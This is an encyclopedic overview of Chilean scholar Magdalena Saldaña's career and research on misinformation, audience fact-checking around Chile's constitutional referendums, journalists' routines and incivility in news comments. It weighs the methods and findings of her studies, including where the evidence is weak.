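# Magdalena Saldaña: career, research on misinformation and fact-checking, and public comments on AI

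## Training, university posts and research networks

Magdalena Saldaña is a Chilean journalism scholar who studies digital news, political communication and false information, including what ordinary news users do when they doubt a story. She works at the School of Communications of the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC) in Santiago, which she joined after a doctorate and a first academic post in Texas. The UC library lists her publications under her full name, Magdalena Carolina Saldaña Villa. The Mexican computer scientist Ana María Magdalena Saldaña Pérez is a different person.

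In her field, misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive, and disinformation is the part of it that someone spreads in order to deceive, though people tend to confuse the terms in everyday speech. A campaign worker who invents a story about a rival candidate and posts it is spreading disinformation, while a voter who believes the story and forwards it unchanged to friends is spreading misinformation. The difference matters for research because a survey can measure whether people believe a false claim without revealing the motives of whoever started it.

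Fact-checking means testing a claim against evidence after someone has made it public, unlike an editor's checks before printing. Newsrooms and specialised organisations do it professionally, and ordinary news users do it with sources they choose themselves. This audience fact-checking is one of Saldaña's main subjects.

### From Concepción to Austin

Saldaña studied journalism at the Universidad de Concepción, in southern Chile, and graduated first in her class, but this did not get her a newsroom job. The regional market had too many journalists and working conditions were poor, so her reporting career consisted of two internships, several stints filling in for absent staff while she was a student, and some years of uncertain freelance work for local media.

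While freelancing, she took a master's degree in social research in the university's sociology department, on a university scholarship. She has said that during the degree she realized she wanted to study research methods and work in a university. She also went abroad for the first time, for an exchange semester at the University of Kassel in Germany, where she took courses in sociology and political economy and struggled to read and write in English. She came home determined to study abroad again.

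For four years Saldaña taught research methods part-time to journalism students, moving between the Universidad de Concepción and two other universities in the city. Chileans call this kind of lecturer a "profe taxi". She says she taught her first university classes in 2008.

A Fulbright scholarship, the United States government's grant for foreign students and scholars, allowed Saldaña to study abroad. She has described herself as an outlier among that year's Chilean winners because she was a woman from outside Santiago working in the social sciences, while most of the group were men from Santiago universities and the hard sciences. Her English scores were decent but not outstanding. Fulbright's staff thought the five universities on her list were too ambitious and added four that they considered more realistic. She eventually applied to ten and was accepted by three, including the University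 of Texas at Austin, which had seemed unlikely to admit her. From her second year there, she also held a Becas Chile grant, the Chilean state's scholarship for postgraduate study abroad. Both scholarships required her to return to Chile afterwards.

Her doctorate is in journalism and mass communication. *Attribute agenda setting and information overload* (2017), an article from just after her doctoral years, is one of the few she wrote alone, and it gives a fair idea of her training. Agenda-setting theory holds that the media influence which issues the public thinks important. Its first level concerns the issues themselves, the second the attributes that news stories attach to an issue, and the third the links among those attributes. Saldaña's article examined a neglected idea from the second level, the "compelling argument", which is an attribute that makes the whole issue seem more important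 to the public. For instance, crime coverage that dwells on the danger to passers-by might make crime seem a more pressing problem than coverage of the same crimes that does not.

To find such attributes, a researcher first has to decide how to measure their prominence in the news. Saldaña ran two studies, one with people coding the stories by hand and one with software. She compared how often an attribute occurs with its degree centrality, the number of other attributes it is connected to. The software identified attributes and estimated centrality efficiently. She also concluded that the total number of times an attribute appears is a simpler guide to compelling arguments than a yes-or-no record of whether each story contains it. The studies show that she was already comfortable with computational text analysis, which helps explain whom she worked with after returning to Chile.

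### Lubbock, then Santiago

Saldaña had not planned to look for work in the United States, given the terms of her scholarships. In the last year of her doctorate, as her classmates were applying for jobs, she checked those terms in detail. Fulbright let its scholars stay for a period of "academic training", and Becas Chile gave them a two-year grace period before they had to return. She applied to 14 universities. Three called her, and two made her an offer.

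She accepted the offer from Texas Tech University in Lubbock, West Texas, and arrived in August 2016 as assistant professor of Hispanic media. She had more administrative work than a new PhD usually gets, because she was also deputy director of the college's institute for international communication and deputy editor of its journal, the *International Journal of Hispanic Media*.

Saldaña stayed a year. Donald Trump won the presidency three months after she arrived, and she began to wonder what she would do if she could not renew her visa. The atmosphere had changed too, and someone told her to "go become American". When UC advertised an open search for an assistant professor of journalism, she applied and gave her job talk over Skype. The faculty council voted unanimously to offer her the tenure-track post with a flexible starting date. On 10 October 2017 she was in her new office in Santiago.

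She worried at the time that colleagues in the north would forget her. They did not, and she still attends the same conferences and serves on the committees and editorial teams of international associations and journals. She has also remarked drily that she is a "token" of diversity there, like many scholars who work in Latin America and other places that people in the discipline regard as peripheral.

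ISOJ's *Magdalena Saldaña*, a speaker's biography for the 2019 International Symposium on Online Journalism in Austin, lists her as an assistant professor at UC. By 2024, within her first seven years there, she was an associate professor teaching digital journalism, social media and research methods. Also in 2024, she returned to her old university to speak on a panel about digital media and democracy in the Americas. Her work has received awards from two American organizations, the Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication and the Midwest Association for Public Opinion Research, according to ISOJ.

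### Two research centres

Besides her university post, Saldaña belongs to two centres funded by Chile's Millennium Science Initiative, a public programme for research groups. The centres differ a good deal in size and purpose.

The larger is the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD), which UC and the Universidad de Chile host jointly and which also draws researchers from four other universities. Its founders wanted to study data at every level, from storage and formats to effects on society, so they brought together computer scientists, statisticians, political scientists and communication scholars. About 100 academics and students came to its first workshop in August 2018. *Instituto Milenio Fundamentos de los Datos*, an early introduction by Miranda, the institute's head of communications, describes five flagship projects. Two concern query languages, the formal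 languages used to request information from a database. One concerns AI systems that can explain their inferences. Another gathers figures on health, schooling, security and similar subjects for parts of Santiago and the Araucanía region with serious social conflicts.

The remaining project, the closest to Saldaña's work, aims to understand what it takes to produce reliable information from the web and social media, and so to develop a sort of antidote to disinformation. Within the project, Miranda prioritises issues that could damage democracy, such as online bubbles that radicalise opinion and the power of false news to mobilise people. Saldaña was a junior researcher at IMFD in 2019 and an associate researcher by 2024. She credits the institute with a deeply interdisciplinary outlook and says her papers would not exist without it and her other networks.

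The other centre is MEPOP, a Millennium Nucleus at Diego Portales University that studies Chilean politics, public opinion and the media. Saldaña was its deputy director in June 2023, when the political scientist Patricio Navia was director, and she still held that title in December 2025.

MEPOP grew out of Chile's attempt to write a new constitution, when researchers could study how the media and social networks affect democratic attitudes and political behaviour while the country's institutions were in question. The nucleus has five lines of research: hate speech and disinformation, political participation on social networks, changing political values, independent politicians, and the competition among different actors' agendas. Its main instrument so far has been the panel survey, in which the same people answer questions more than once. The 2022 edition had three waves, before and after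 the constitutional plebiscite.

The group is small by IMFD standards. In June 2023 it had eight associate researchers, including Navia and Saldaña, plus 14 assistant researchers and five doctoral students. It had published 14 articles in ISI-indexed journals by then, and a handful in other indexed journals. Saldaña and Navia directed a lecture on politics and the media in "Constituent Chile", and the nucleus also runs talks on research methods for people who study public opinion.

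### *Digital Journalism* and the co-authors

Saldaña's most visible international post is at *Digital Journalism*, an academic journal founded in 2013 whose subjects include misinformation, news audiences and the use of AI in newsrooms. According to the journal's *About this journal* page, the editors screen each submission before at least two anonymous reviewers read it, and they accept about one in five. Saldaña started there as an international engagement editor and became an associate editor in January 2022, under editor-in-chief Oscar Westlund of Oslo Metropolitan University.

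Two years later Saldaña was the longest-serving associate editor. Kristy Hess and Edson Tandoc, who had been associate editors since 2018, stepped down at the end of 2023, and Lei Guo of Fudan University and Jan Lauren Boyles of Iowa State University replaced them. Guo also has a connection to Austin, where she earned her doctorate in 2014. She and the agenda-setting scholar Maxwell McCombs then edited the 2016 book in which Saldaña and Alberto Ardèvol-Abreu extended the idea of compelling arguments to the third level of agenda-setting theory.

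Saldaña and Westlund have written together largely about the journal itself. She was one of four editors who looked back on its history in Westlund, Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Journalism*. *A Transforming Digital Journalism Editorial Team Calls for a Tribute* (Westlund and Saldaña Villa, 2024) thanks the outgoing editors and introduces the new ones. The UC library's record lists MEPOP as its funder. Saldaña and six colleagues set out an agenda for the field in Westlund, Boyles and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Journalism (Studies)*, which explains the kinds of article the journal wants and points to good examples. These editors' texts do not report research findings of hers.

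Saldaña's research partnerships are mostly based in Chile. Marcelo Santos has written with her about audience fact-checking and the messaging service Telegram. He and Ximena Orchard were assistant researchers at MEPOP in 2023. Saldaña and Navia work together as director and deputy. She wrote a 2021 article with Lourdes Cueva Chacón on why investigative reporters in Latin America collaborate. She also wrote *Comments that hurt* (2022) with Valentina Proust, then at the University of Pennsylvania, on how readers of a Chilean news site write about groups such as immigrants and LGBTQ+ people.

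In 2024 Saldaña counted 37 papers on her CV, 29 of them published since her return to Chile, or about four a year. She was the sole author of three. She says she collaborates because people with different and complementary views improve a piece of work, and she advises younger academics to build teams, approach more experienced colleagues and ask for mentoring without embarrassment. To make that easier for other women in the field, she and several colleagues organised a first meeting on women in academia in 2023, ahead of the annual congress of Chile's association of communication researchers.

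Saldaña co-wrote 34 of the 37 papers, so very few of the findings credited to her are hers alone. The count doesn't show how she and her co-authors divided the work on each paper.

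## Surveys of misinformation, voting and audience fact-checking

Two of Saldaña's surveys concern Chile's attempt to replace the constitution inherited from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. After a rise in public transport fares set off mass protests in October 2019, the political parties agreed to ask voters whether they wanted a new constitution. In October 2020, 78% said yes and 79% chose an elected convention to write it (Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya, *The Impact of Socio-Political Cleavages on Constitutional Referendums*, 2025). In a second referendum, on 4 September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the convention's draft. Saldaña and her co-authors studied fact-checking around the first vote and belief in false claims around the second.

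### What a panel can show

Both studies are two-wave panel surveys. A single survey might find that people who read alternative news sites also check facts often, but either habit could have led to the other. With a panel, researchers can measure news use in the first wave and fact-checking in the second, so they at least measure the supposed cause before the supposed effect. If they ask the same question in both waves, they can also see whose answers changed.

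The order of events doesn't prove a cause, though. A strong interest in politics may lead someone both to read more news sites in September and to check more claims in November. Researchers can adjust for interest in politics if they measured it, but not for things they never asked about.

An experiment avoids this problem through random assignment. For example, in *Rethinking the Role of Issue-Voting in Referenda*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez showed Chileans pairs of imaginary constitutions with randomly varied clauses. If people chose constitutions with a certain clause more often, the clause was the reason, because chance alone had decided who saw it. Researchers can't randomly assign Chileans to read one newspaper for years, so a panel is often the best design available for studying news habits.

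### Fact-checking around the 2020 referendum

Many people in Chile regard the established press as close to the political right, and trust in it fell sharply after the 2019 protests. In *Sherlock-wannabes or when the audience fact-checks*, Saldaña and Santos (2023) therefore expected people who doubted a story to turn to alternative media rather than follow the usual advice to look it up in a well-known news outlet.

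They defined alternative media as outlets that differ from legacy media in form and content, regardless of their politics or quality. The term covers both Ciper, a mainly subscription-funded investigative site that critics sometimes call left-leaning, and the right-wing site El Líbero. They hypothesized that using such media leads to fact-checking, and that the strength of this effect depends on the combination of a person's education and ideology.

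Saldaña and Santos recruited people through paid advertisements on Facebook and Twitter. The first wave, from 21 September to 6 October 2020, had 1,036 respondents. The second, from the day after the referendum until 29 November, had only 415, and the statistical models use 307 of them. The sample was not random and was somewhat more educated than the country's population.

In the second wave, people reported how often they verified political information that challenged their beliefs, from 1 (never) to 4 (all the time). The average was 2.8. The data on news use, education, ideology, age, gender and income came from the first wave. Saldaña and Santos sorted the news sources using factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. News on Twitter grouped with digital-only outlets, apart from the other social networks and the websites of legacy media. Saldaña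 and Santos used these two items to measure alternative media use. The measure is loose because the two items correlate at only 0.24 and plenty of legacy journalism circulates on Twitter.

The first model supported the first hypothesis, though the effect was small. A person one standard deviation higher in alternative media use was 0.13 standard deviations higher in fact-checking. Age had a larger effect (−0.23), with younger people checking more often. Legacy media use made practically no difference (0.01). The whole model explained 10% of the variation in fact-checking.

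The second model let the effect of alternative media vary with education (E) and ideology (I, from left to right). The effect is then a sum:

b₁ + b₂E + b₃I + b₄EI

The last term is the three-way interaction, and its standardised coefficient of −1.80 was statistically significant. The coefficient for alternative media alone, b₁, changed from 0.13 to −0.86. This doesn't mean that such media discouraged checking, because b₁ describes a person who scores zero on both education and ideology, and both scales start at one. *Mediation, Moderation, and Conditional Process Analysis*, a guide for psychologists, aims to clear up common confusions, including misreadings of this kind of coefficient.

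Each number below is the difference in fact-checking within a particular group, in points on the four-point scale, associated with one more point of alternative media use.

| Education | Left-leaning | Moderate | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| College | 0.31 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| Graduate school | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.13 |

Only the four estimates for left-leaning and moderate people with a college or graduate education are statistically significant. Ideology made a difference among highly educated people but hardly any among the rest. Saldaña and Santos attribute this to the slant of the legacy press. They argue that an educated conservative who sees an unwelcome claim can probably find a rebuttal in a mainstream newspaper, while an educated left-winger distrusts that newspaper and looks elsewhere. They stress that people on the right also check facts, but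 without this link to alternative media.

All three estimates in the top row are close to zero, and their margins of error include zero. People without a college education may well check facts, but in this sample those who used more alternative media did not clearly check more. This makes it harder to accept the paper's claims that less educated users of alternative media do check challenging information, whatever their politics, and that such outlets could help people who are vulnerable to misinformation become more critical.

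Respondents reported how often they verified information and, separately, where they got their news, but they were not asked which sources they used to verify it. The authors infer that heavy users of alternative media also check facts there, which is reasonable but was not measured. They also did not adjust for how often people checked facts in the first wave, so people who already checked facts often may have been drawn to alternative media.

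### Correcting beliefs or confirming them

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to undervalue evidence against it. Selective exposure is the related habit of choosing news sources one agrees with, and often avoiding those one disagrees with. There are so many outlets that a determined reader can nearly always find one that shares their views.

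Two people could truthfully answer that they verify challenging information "all the time" but check it in different ways. For example, if two supporters of a new constitution read that it would drive away investors, one might search only until she finds a friendly website that calls the claim nonsense, while the other might compare several forecasts and decide that the claim is partly right.

Some of the evidence suggests that people use fact-checking to confirm what they already believe. Saldaña and Santos cite earlier research in which highly educated people held on to their views when the facts contradicted them, perhaps because they were better at arguing back. In their own survey, the strongest effects are among educated people at one end of the political scale. They call reliance on alternative media for fact-checking during polarised political events "somewhat problematic", because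 such outlets can be partisan or have less professional routines.

But looking up an unwelcome claim takes more effort than ignoring it, and anyone who believes that the main newspapers lean right has good reason to consult other sources. Saldaña and Santos also cite a study in Chile by Bachmann and colleagues, in which professional fact-checks corrected false beliefs even when the correction went against people's politics. Whether amateur checking does the same depends on the sources people choose.

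The 2020 data can't settle the matter, because the model doesn't include what people believed before or after checking. The survey question also left out information that respondents agreed with. People who often check unwelcome claims but rarely check welcome ones show confirmation bias, even if they check each claim carefully. Saldaña and Santos suggest measuring belief in misinformation in future studies.

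### False claims and the 2022 referendum

For her next panel study, *Your house won’t be yours anymore!* (2024), Saldaña worked with Ximena Orchard, Sebastián Rivera and Guillermo Bustamante-Pavez to survey 1,332 people before and after the 2022 referendum. According to LatAm Journalism Review's *Are legacy media outlets an effective shield against misinformation?*, the first wave covered news habits, trust in the media, political ideology and belief in false claims about the constitutional process. In the second, respondents reported how they had voted.

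On 31 March 2022 *Las Últimas Noticias*, one of Chile's best-selling newspapers, reported on its front page that workers would no longer own their pension savings. The claim came from Bernardo Fontaine, a member of the convention, and the paper presented it as fact, although it was speculation about a text the convention was still writing. Such claims are hard to check because they are partly predictions and opinions. Saldaña raised this difficulty again when discussing the 2023 draft, in remarks published by the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile (2023).

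The model in the study is a chain: news use changes belief in misinformation, and belief changes the vote. Statisticians call this mediation, and it has three parts:

- Path a is the difference in belief that goes with one more point of news use.
- Path b is the difference in the vote that goes with one more point of belief, among people with the same news use.
- The direct effect is whatever difference news use still makes to the vote once belief is taken into account.

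The indirect effect, the part that runs through belief, is the product a × b. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that one more point of television news use goes with 0.3 points more belief in false claims, and that each point of belief goes with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of voting "reject". The indirect effect is 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. If television news also raises the chance of a "reject" vote by 4 points in other ways, the total is 7. (Real models of a yes-or-no vote usually work with odds, and there the parts don't add up so neatly.)

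Trust in the media is a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of a path. The authors expected people who trusted the media to be less likely to believe misinformation. In the invented example, path a might be 0.5 among viewers who distrust the media and 0.1 among those who trust it, so the indirect effect would be 5 points in the first group and 1 point in the second.

They found instead that people who got their news from television, radio and print were more likely to believe false claims, however much they trusted the news. Getting news from digital media or social networks was not associated with believing the claims. People who believed them were more likely to vote against the draft, and news use was also directly related to the vote.

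The result for trust might not hold in a country where more people trust the news and the press earns that trust. In Chile, Fernández and Núñez-Mussa put trust in the news at 32% in 2024, among the lowest figures in the Reuters Institute's global survey. Saldaña and her co-authors conclude that persuading people to trust the news is a poor defence against misinformation if the news repeats false claims. They would rather have audiences read critically and newsrooms publish later but without errors.

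Marcelo Mendoza, a computer scientist at UC, said in Lincoln Daily News' *Chile battles flood of 'half truths' as constitution vote nears* (2022) that false claims travelled three times faster on Twitter than news from reputable outlets. But people can share or see a claim without believing it, which may explain the result for social networks. Saldaña's team suggests that Chileans are sceptical of what they read there. *Social Media and Belief in Misinformation in Mexico* (2024) is also consistent with small effects, as it found no statistically significant indirect, moderated or reciprocal relationships.

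### Did professional news amplify misinformation?

Saldaña and her co-authors think that misleading claims were part of the campaign and that the media, intentionally or not, passed them on in their coverage. Ownership may have made this worse. Two groups, El Mercurio and COPESA, control more than 90% of the print media, and the researchers regard the main conglomerates as aligned with the right. They think most of the false information in circulation favoured rejection.

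Research on television coverage partly supports this. The national television council (CNTV, 2022) analysed 737 hours from 17 programmes in the month before the vote. News bulletins and morning shows prioritised the campaign over the content of the draft, while programmes made for the referendum spent more time on the proposal. Campaign coverage gives politicians a chance to repeat misleading claims, but the hours of coverage do not show how many false claims were broadcast or how often presenters corrected them.

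In a 2022 telephone survey of 2,022 people that Mediabanco reported, 52% said they had come across false news or disinformation about the plebiscite on social networks and 35% said they had seen false news on television. These figures don't contradict the panel's findings, because people who recognise a falsehood don't believe it. A misleading claim from a familiar newsreader may be harder to spot.

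The weakest part of the argument is the link from news use to belief. The authors measured both in the first wave, so for this step the panel has no advantage over a single survey. Opponents of the draft may have chosen television and newspapers that suited their views, and believed the false claims because they already opposed it. The authors acknowledge that people more easily believe claims that support the vote they already intend to cast. If prior hostility to the draft produced both the belief and the vote, the product a × b would overstate the effect of misinformation.

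The measure of belief raises a similar problem. When most of the false claims favour one side, its supporters will look more gullible than they would in a test with claims from both sides. *A Credibility Divide?* (2024), another two-wave Chilean survey, partly addresses this because it included true statements as well as false ones, which separates people who can tell the difference from those who believe, or doubt, everything.

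Self-reported news use can also be inaccurate, because people misremember how much news they consume, and those who like to think of themselves as well informed may exaggerate. Careless errors tend to hide a real relationship, but exaggeration that is correlated with political views can create a false one. *The Electoral Misinformation Nexus* (Mont’Alverne, Arguedas and colleagues, 2024) avoided relying on memory by using a record of 42 million clicks by 2,200 internet users. However, clicks would not have captured the broadcast and printed news that mattered most in Chile. A stronger test there would compare what each outlet broadcast or printed with changes in its audience's beliefs over several survey waves.

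### Other explanations of the 2022 vote

Even a sound estimate of how misinformation affected individual voters would not show how much it contributed to the result. The draft lost by 62% to 38%, so false claims would have decided the outcome only if they moved about one voter in eight from "approve" to "reject". Political scientists have proposed several other reasons for the defeat.

One explanation is that voters disliked the draft's contents. It would have made Chile a "plurinational" state with separate justice systems for indigenous peoples, abolished the Senate and protected abortion. The experiment by Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez tested part of this explanation during the campaign. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary constitutions, which differed in the character of the state, the legislature, pensions, and the balance between property and the environment. People who intended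 to vote "reject" were mostly indifferent to the clauses, but they preferred a unitary state. Across the whole sample, publicly backed pensions, as in the 2022 draft, were more popular than the existing system.

This makes it less likely that voters rejected the draft because of the clauses themselves, but misinformation may still have contributed. The experimenters described each clause briefly and neutrally, whereas voters had also heard that the state would take their savings. Someone could favor public pensions in the experiment and still vote against the draft in September because they feared losing their own pension.

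Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez emphasise support for the government. President Gabriel Boric had backed the draft, and his approval fell from 50% when he took office in March to 37% by the referendum. In their models, a one-unit rise in support for the government went with a 56% increase in the probability of voting "approve", compared with 5% for a shift of one standard deviation to the left. The units differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that a researcher who adjusts only for left-right ideology could miss much of what people felt about the draft before they met any false claim.

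In the same models, people who said they had come across fake news were more likely to vote "approve". Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez attribute this to the "approve" campaign, which made a point of denouncing fake news. Politics evidently affects whether people report having seen fake news, so Saldaña's team was wise to ask about belief in particular claims.

Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya found that older social divisions also mattered, using results from 345 municipalities and an online poll of 2,117 people by MEPOP, where Saldaña is deputy director. Among evangelicals, 59% intended to vote "reject" and 13% "approve". Among people who thought an authoritarian government could sometimes be preferable, the figures were 62% and 11%. Rural municipalities also leaned towards "reject". Presidential approval was the strongest predictor, but religion and attitudes to democracy still made a difference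 after controlling for it. Morales and Pérez-Cosgaya judge that fake news "may have had a marginal impact", mainly on less informed voters, but this is their opinion, as their models include no measure of belief in false claims.

The electorate had changed too. Voting was voluntary in 2020 and compulsory in 2022, and turnout rose from 51% to almost 86%, adding nearly 5.5 million voters. "Reject" did better in municipalities where turnout rose most. Many people who voted in 2022 had therefore never endorsed the process, so misinformation need not have changed their minds.

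Finally, voters may have been judging the convention. Some members came to sessions in costume, and one admitted that he had lied about having cancer, which had been the centre of his election campaign. Confidence in the convention fell from almost 60% in January 2022 to 40% in May. The press covered these scandals widely, so regular viewers of television news could have turned against the draft after watching accurate reports. This might help explain the direct effect that Saldaña and her co-authors found.

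*Claims of ownership, claims of dignity* studied social media stories about housing during the campaign and found a clash between the ideal of owning a home through one's own effort and the ideal of housing as a matter of dignity. A person who agrees in a survey that the new constitution would take away people's houses may believe it literally, or may mean that home ownership deserves better protection. The survey data would not distinguish between the two, and a fact-check could correct only the literal belief.

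## Interview and text studies of journalism and online platforms

Saldaña has interviewed reporters, analysed news stories and reader comments, and looked at the design of a messaging app. She used these methods to study how journalists make the news and what readers write underneath it, which are hard to learn about by questioning voters.

### An earthquake as a political story

In *Exposing the president*, Saldaña (2019) studied why the Chilean press, particularly on the right, concentrated on President Michelle Bachelet when covering the 2014 Iquique earthquake. Journalists usually cover disasters through the stories of victims. The magnitude 8.2 earthquake struck off northern Chile on the night of 1 April. The government told 900,000 people to leave the coast, they went calmly, and the damage was limited.

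Bachelet had also been president in February 2010, when a much stronger earthquake hit central and southern Chile. Her government failed to issue a tsunami alert, and the waves killed 156 people and left 25 missing. The 2014 earthquake came just after she returned to office.

Saldaña contacted 15 reporters who had covered the disaster, and seven agreed to talk to her over Skype in 2017. Three worked for *La Tercera*, two for EMOL (the website of *El Mercurio*), and two for *La Nación*, a former state newspaper then linked to the left. She used the constant comparative method, repeatedly comparing new passages of the transcripts with earlier ones and grouping them into themes.

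The political angle came from the editors. One *La Tercera* reporter remembered an editor insisting on a place aboard Bachelet's plane to Iquique, even if it meant dressing up as a flight attendant. The reporters gave several reasons for this interest. Bachelet's opponent in the recent election had campaigned on the deaths of 2010, so comparing the two disasters seemed the obvious story. *La Tercera* also prides itself on background and analysis that *El Mercurio* doesn't have. One of its journalists said the paper had made it a goal to expose the president and "likes seeing Bachelet weak".

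Saldaña concludes that the political angle reflected the ideology of the Chilean media more than a turn to more serious reporting. Her evidence for this is weaker than her evidence that editors chose the angle. She quotes only one journalist on the ideological motive, and an editor without that motive might also have wanted to know whether Bachelet would do better the second time. It would help to know how *La Nación* chose its angle, but she quotes its reporters only on their access to politicians. She leaves open whether the coverage would have differed under another government.

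The reporters used social media mainly to follow politicians they already knew. One saw a minister's tweet about the Communist Party and called him to get his opinion on the record. Another thought many online commenters were badly informed, even dangerous, and did not use their comments. A third paid attention to comments on a story only if they came from sources. Researchers call this normalisation, meaning that journalists fit a new tool into an old routine. During the 2008 Mumbai attacks, by contrast, newsrooms searched social media for eyewitness accounts.

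The routine makes more sense if politicians are the readers who matter, as two of the seven interviewees said. It also has drawbacks. A foreign minister who disliked a story stopped taking its author's calls, and the editor had to intervene. A *La Nación* reporter admitted that journalists sometimes write things that aren't newsworthy to keep a source friendly.

The seven interviewees were recalling events from three years earlier and can't represent Chilean journalists as a whole, nor does Saldaña claim that they do. She also cites a 2013 survey in which at least 45% of Chilean journalists said they had been asked to cover something because it involved an owner, a board executive or an advertiser. Pressure from above is evidently common, though that figure mostly concerns business interests rather than party politics.

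### Why investigative reporters work together

Working with other newsrooms may give reporters some protection from pressure. In *Stronger and Safer Together*, Cueva Chacón and Saldaña Villa (2020) studied why investigative journalists in Latin America increasingly collaborate, within their own countries and across borders, and what gets in the way. They used statistical and qualitative methods to analyse survey answers from 251 journalists in the investigative units of the region's news outlets.

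The journalists collaborate to give an investigation more impact, reach a larger audience and cover the whole of a big story. Safety is another important motive, because partners can share security measures and get round censorship. If newsrooms in three countries hold the same documents, threatening one may not stop publication. Cueva Chacón told Higgins Joyce (2021), in *Review of Digital Journalism Special issue on Latin America*, that safety in numbers matters especially in collaborations within one country, where it helps reporters withstand attacks when they investigate corruption. She said cross-border projects also draw attention to subjects that legacy media can't or won't cover, such as the environment and human rights.

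The greatest difficulty in joint projects is coordinating the teams, especially when they work in different countries. Digital skills help, but not by themselves. According to Higgins Joyce, digital knowledge together with years of experience was among the factors most closely related to collaborating. It isn't clear whether the skills or the collaboration came first, since reporters may also learn digital skills during joint projects.

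The survey measured journalists' motives, so it can't show whether those who collaborate suffer fewer attacks. It also left out reporters at outlets without an investigative unit, some of whom may need allies more.

### Telegram and "subversive affordances"

Software can also frustrate censorship, sometimes without any effort by its users. An affordance is something an object makes possible for its user, as a handle makes it possible to pull a door open. Santos, Saldaña and Tsyganova (2021), in *Subversive affordances as a form of digital transnational activism*, call an affordance "subversive" if developers built it into a technology to oppose the values that a state or another powerful organisation enforces, even if users have no political aim themselves.

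Their example is the proxy in the messaging app Telegram. If a government orders internet providers to block Telegram's own addresses, the app can connect to a proxy, an intermediary server that passes the messages on. Telegram added this function in 2017, after some countries had blocked the app, and called it an "anti-censorship tool". Russia began its own block in April 2018, after the company refused to give the security services access to messages. The authorities blocked more than 18 million internet addresses in the first weeks, but the app kept working, and they lifted the ban in June 2020.

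Two weeks into the block, the researchers posted a questionnaire in a Telegram news group on VK, Russia's main social network, and received 1,000 replies. Asked how they got round the block, 42% said they had configured the app themselves, 33% had found instructions online, 4% had needed someone's help and 21% had not had to do anything.

Santos and colleagues then used cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, and found five types of user. They called the people who had done nothing the "Subverted", because the app had defied the government on their behalf. A second cluster analysis, of this group alone, found two subgroups with weaker digital skills, one mostly female and the other with the highest average age. They called both subgroups the "Undeprived", because these people would probably have lost access without the proxy. When Brazil blocked WhatsApp for 13 hours in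 2015, users had to install separate software to get round the block, and about three in ten failed.

In the paper, the transnational activist is the company. It opposes a government in the name of free speech and privacy, and its users take part whether they mean to or not.

The comparison with Brazil is weaker than it looks, though. All four answers in the Russian questionnaire assumed that the respondent had got round the block, so the questionnaire could not measure how many people failed. Anyone who had lost access was also less likely to be reading a Telegram news group. Even if people answered "no action was needed", that doesn't prove the proxy kept them connected. Some internet providers refused to enforce the block, Telegram kept changing its addresses, and in the first days many people had to click a link or change a setting to activate a proxy. The study makes a good case that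 developers can build resistance into an app, but it can't show how many Russians stayed connected because of this one feature.

Santos and colleagues also warn that the same privacy protects terrorists, and that a company that can send new connection settings to millions of phones could send other changes without its users' consent.

### Counting what the news emphasises

Saldaña's text studies measure what journalists and readers have written. Her 2017 article, *Attribute agenda setting and information overload*, looked for "compelling arguments", which are attributes of an issue that make the whole issue seem more important. The article used different measures of prominence.

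If one newspaper story about crime mentions the danger to passers-by once and another mentions it eight times, a yes-or-no record gives that attribute a score of two, because it appears in both stories. Its absolute frequency is nine. Saldaña preferred absolute frequency, which preserves the repetition that, according to the theory, should impress readers.

An attribute's degree centrality depends only on its links to other attributes. If the danger to passers-by appears together with police numbers, street lighting and night buses, it has three links, however often each is mentioned. The idea comes from the theory's third level. Guo, Vu and McCombs (2012) explain that the media can bundle several issues or attributes and make the whole bundle prominent in people's minds at once. The software is useful because working out these links by hand for a large collection of stories would take a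 very long time.

A simple count treats a frightening mention and a reassuring one alike. This may leave out something important, because *Deepening the concept of ‘compelling arguments’*, a later study of climate news, found that the emotions attached to an attribute, including anger and sadness, strongly influenced how important the public thought the issue was. Text alone also can't show that a particular reader changed their mind. *Compelling Arguments and Selective Agenda Setting* addresses this by matching individuals' opinions with the content of the media they use.

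### Incivility in readers' comments

Saldaña and Valentina Proust studied whether news about marginalised groups leads to reasoned discussion or abuse. They analysed 1,176 stories and 4,225 comments collected between October 2018 and March 2019 from the Facebook page of Radio Bío Bío, Chile's most trusted news outlet. They compared four subjects (immigration, feminism, LGBTQ+ people and discrimination against people with disabilities) with seven common news topics, such as politics, health and sport.

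Three trained students coded the material by hand. A comment counted as uncivil if it contained profanity, an insult or a negative stereotype, and as deliberative if it offered evidence or asked a genuine question.

The four minority subjects made up less than 8% of the stories, while sport made up almost half. Stories about marginalised groups attracted about 260 comments on average, compared with 80 for the other subjects, although the researchers had expected them to attract fewer. Their comments were also more often uncivil (34%, compared with 20% elsewhere). Fewer than 4% of all comments were deliberative, with little difference between the two sets of subjects.

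There was no clear difference in incivility between people using apparent real names and those using nicknames, though anonymous comments were somewhat more likely to be deliberative. Men's comments had about 20% higher odds of being uncivil than women's. Proust and Saldaña (2022) also found more incivility among men in *What a Nasty Girl!*, a study of 1,961 comments on a Chilean news website.

Incivility varied a good deal within the minority and mainstream categories. Politics, classed as mainstream in the study, had 39.5% uncivil comments, practically the same as immigration (39.7%) and more than feminism or LGBTQ+ issues. Health (10%) and science (12%) helped lower the mainstream average. Controversy may therefore explain part of the apparent hostility to minorities. Research on election coverage is consistent with this explanation. *I Don't Want You to Be My President!* (2020), which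 analysed 4,670 comments from Chile's 2017 presidential campaign, found more incivility than studies in the global North had.

An uncivil comment on a story about a minority isn't necessarily an attack on that minority. In stories about disabled people suffering discrimination, many readers swore because they were angry on the victims' behalf. The coding recorded rude language but not its target, except in the case of stereotypes. One comment clearly did attack a minority, describing immigrants as "leprous, drug traffickers, prostitutes, and criminals".

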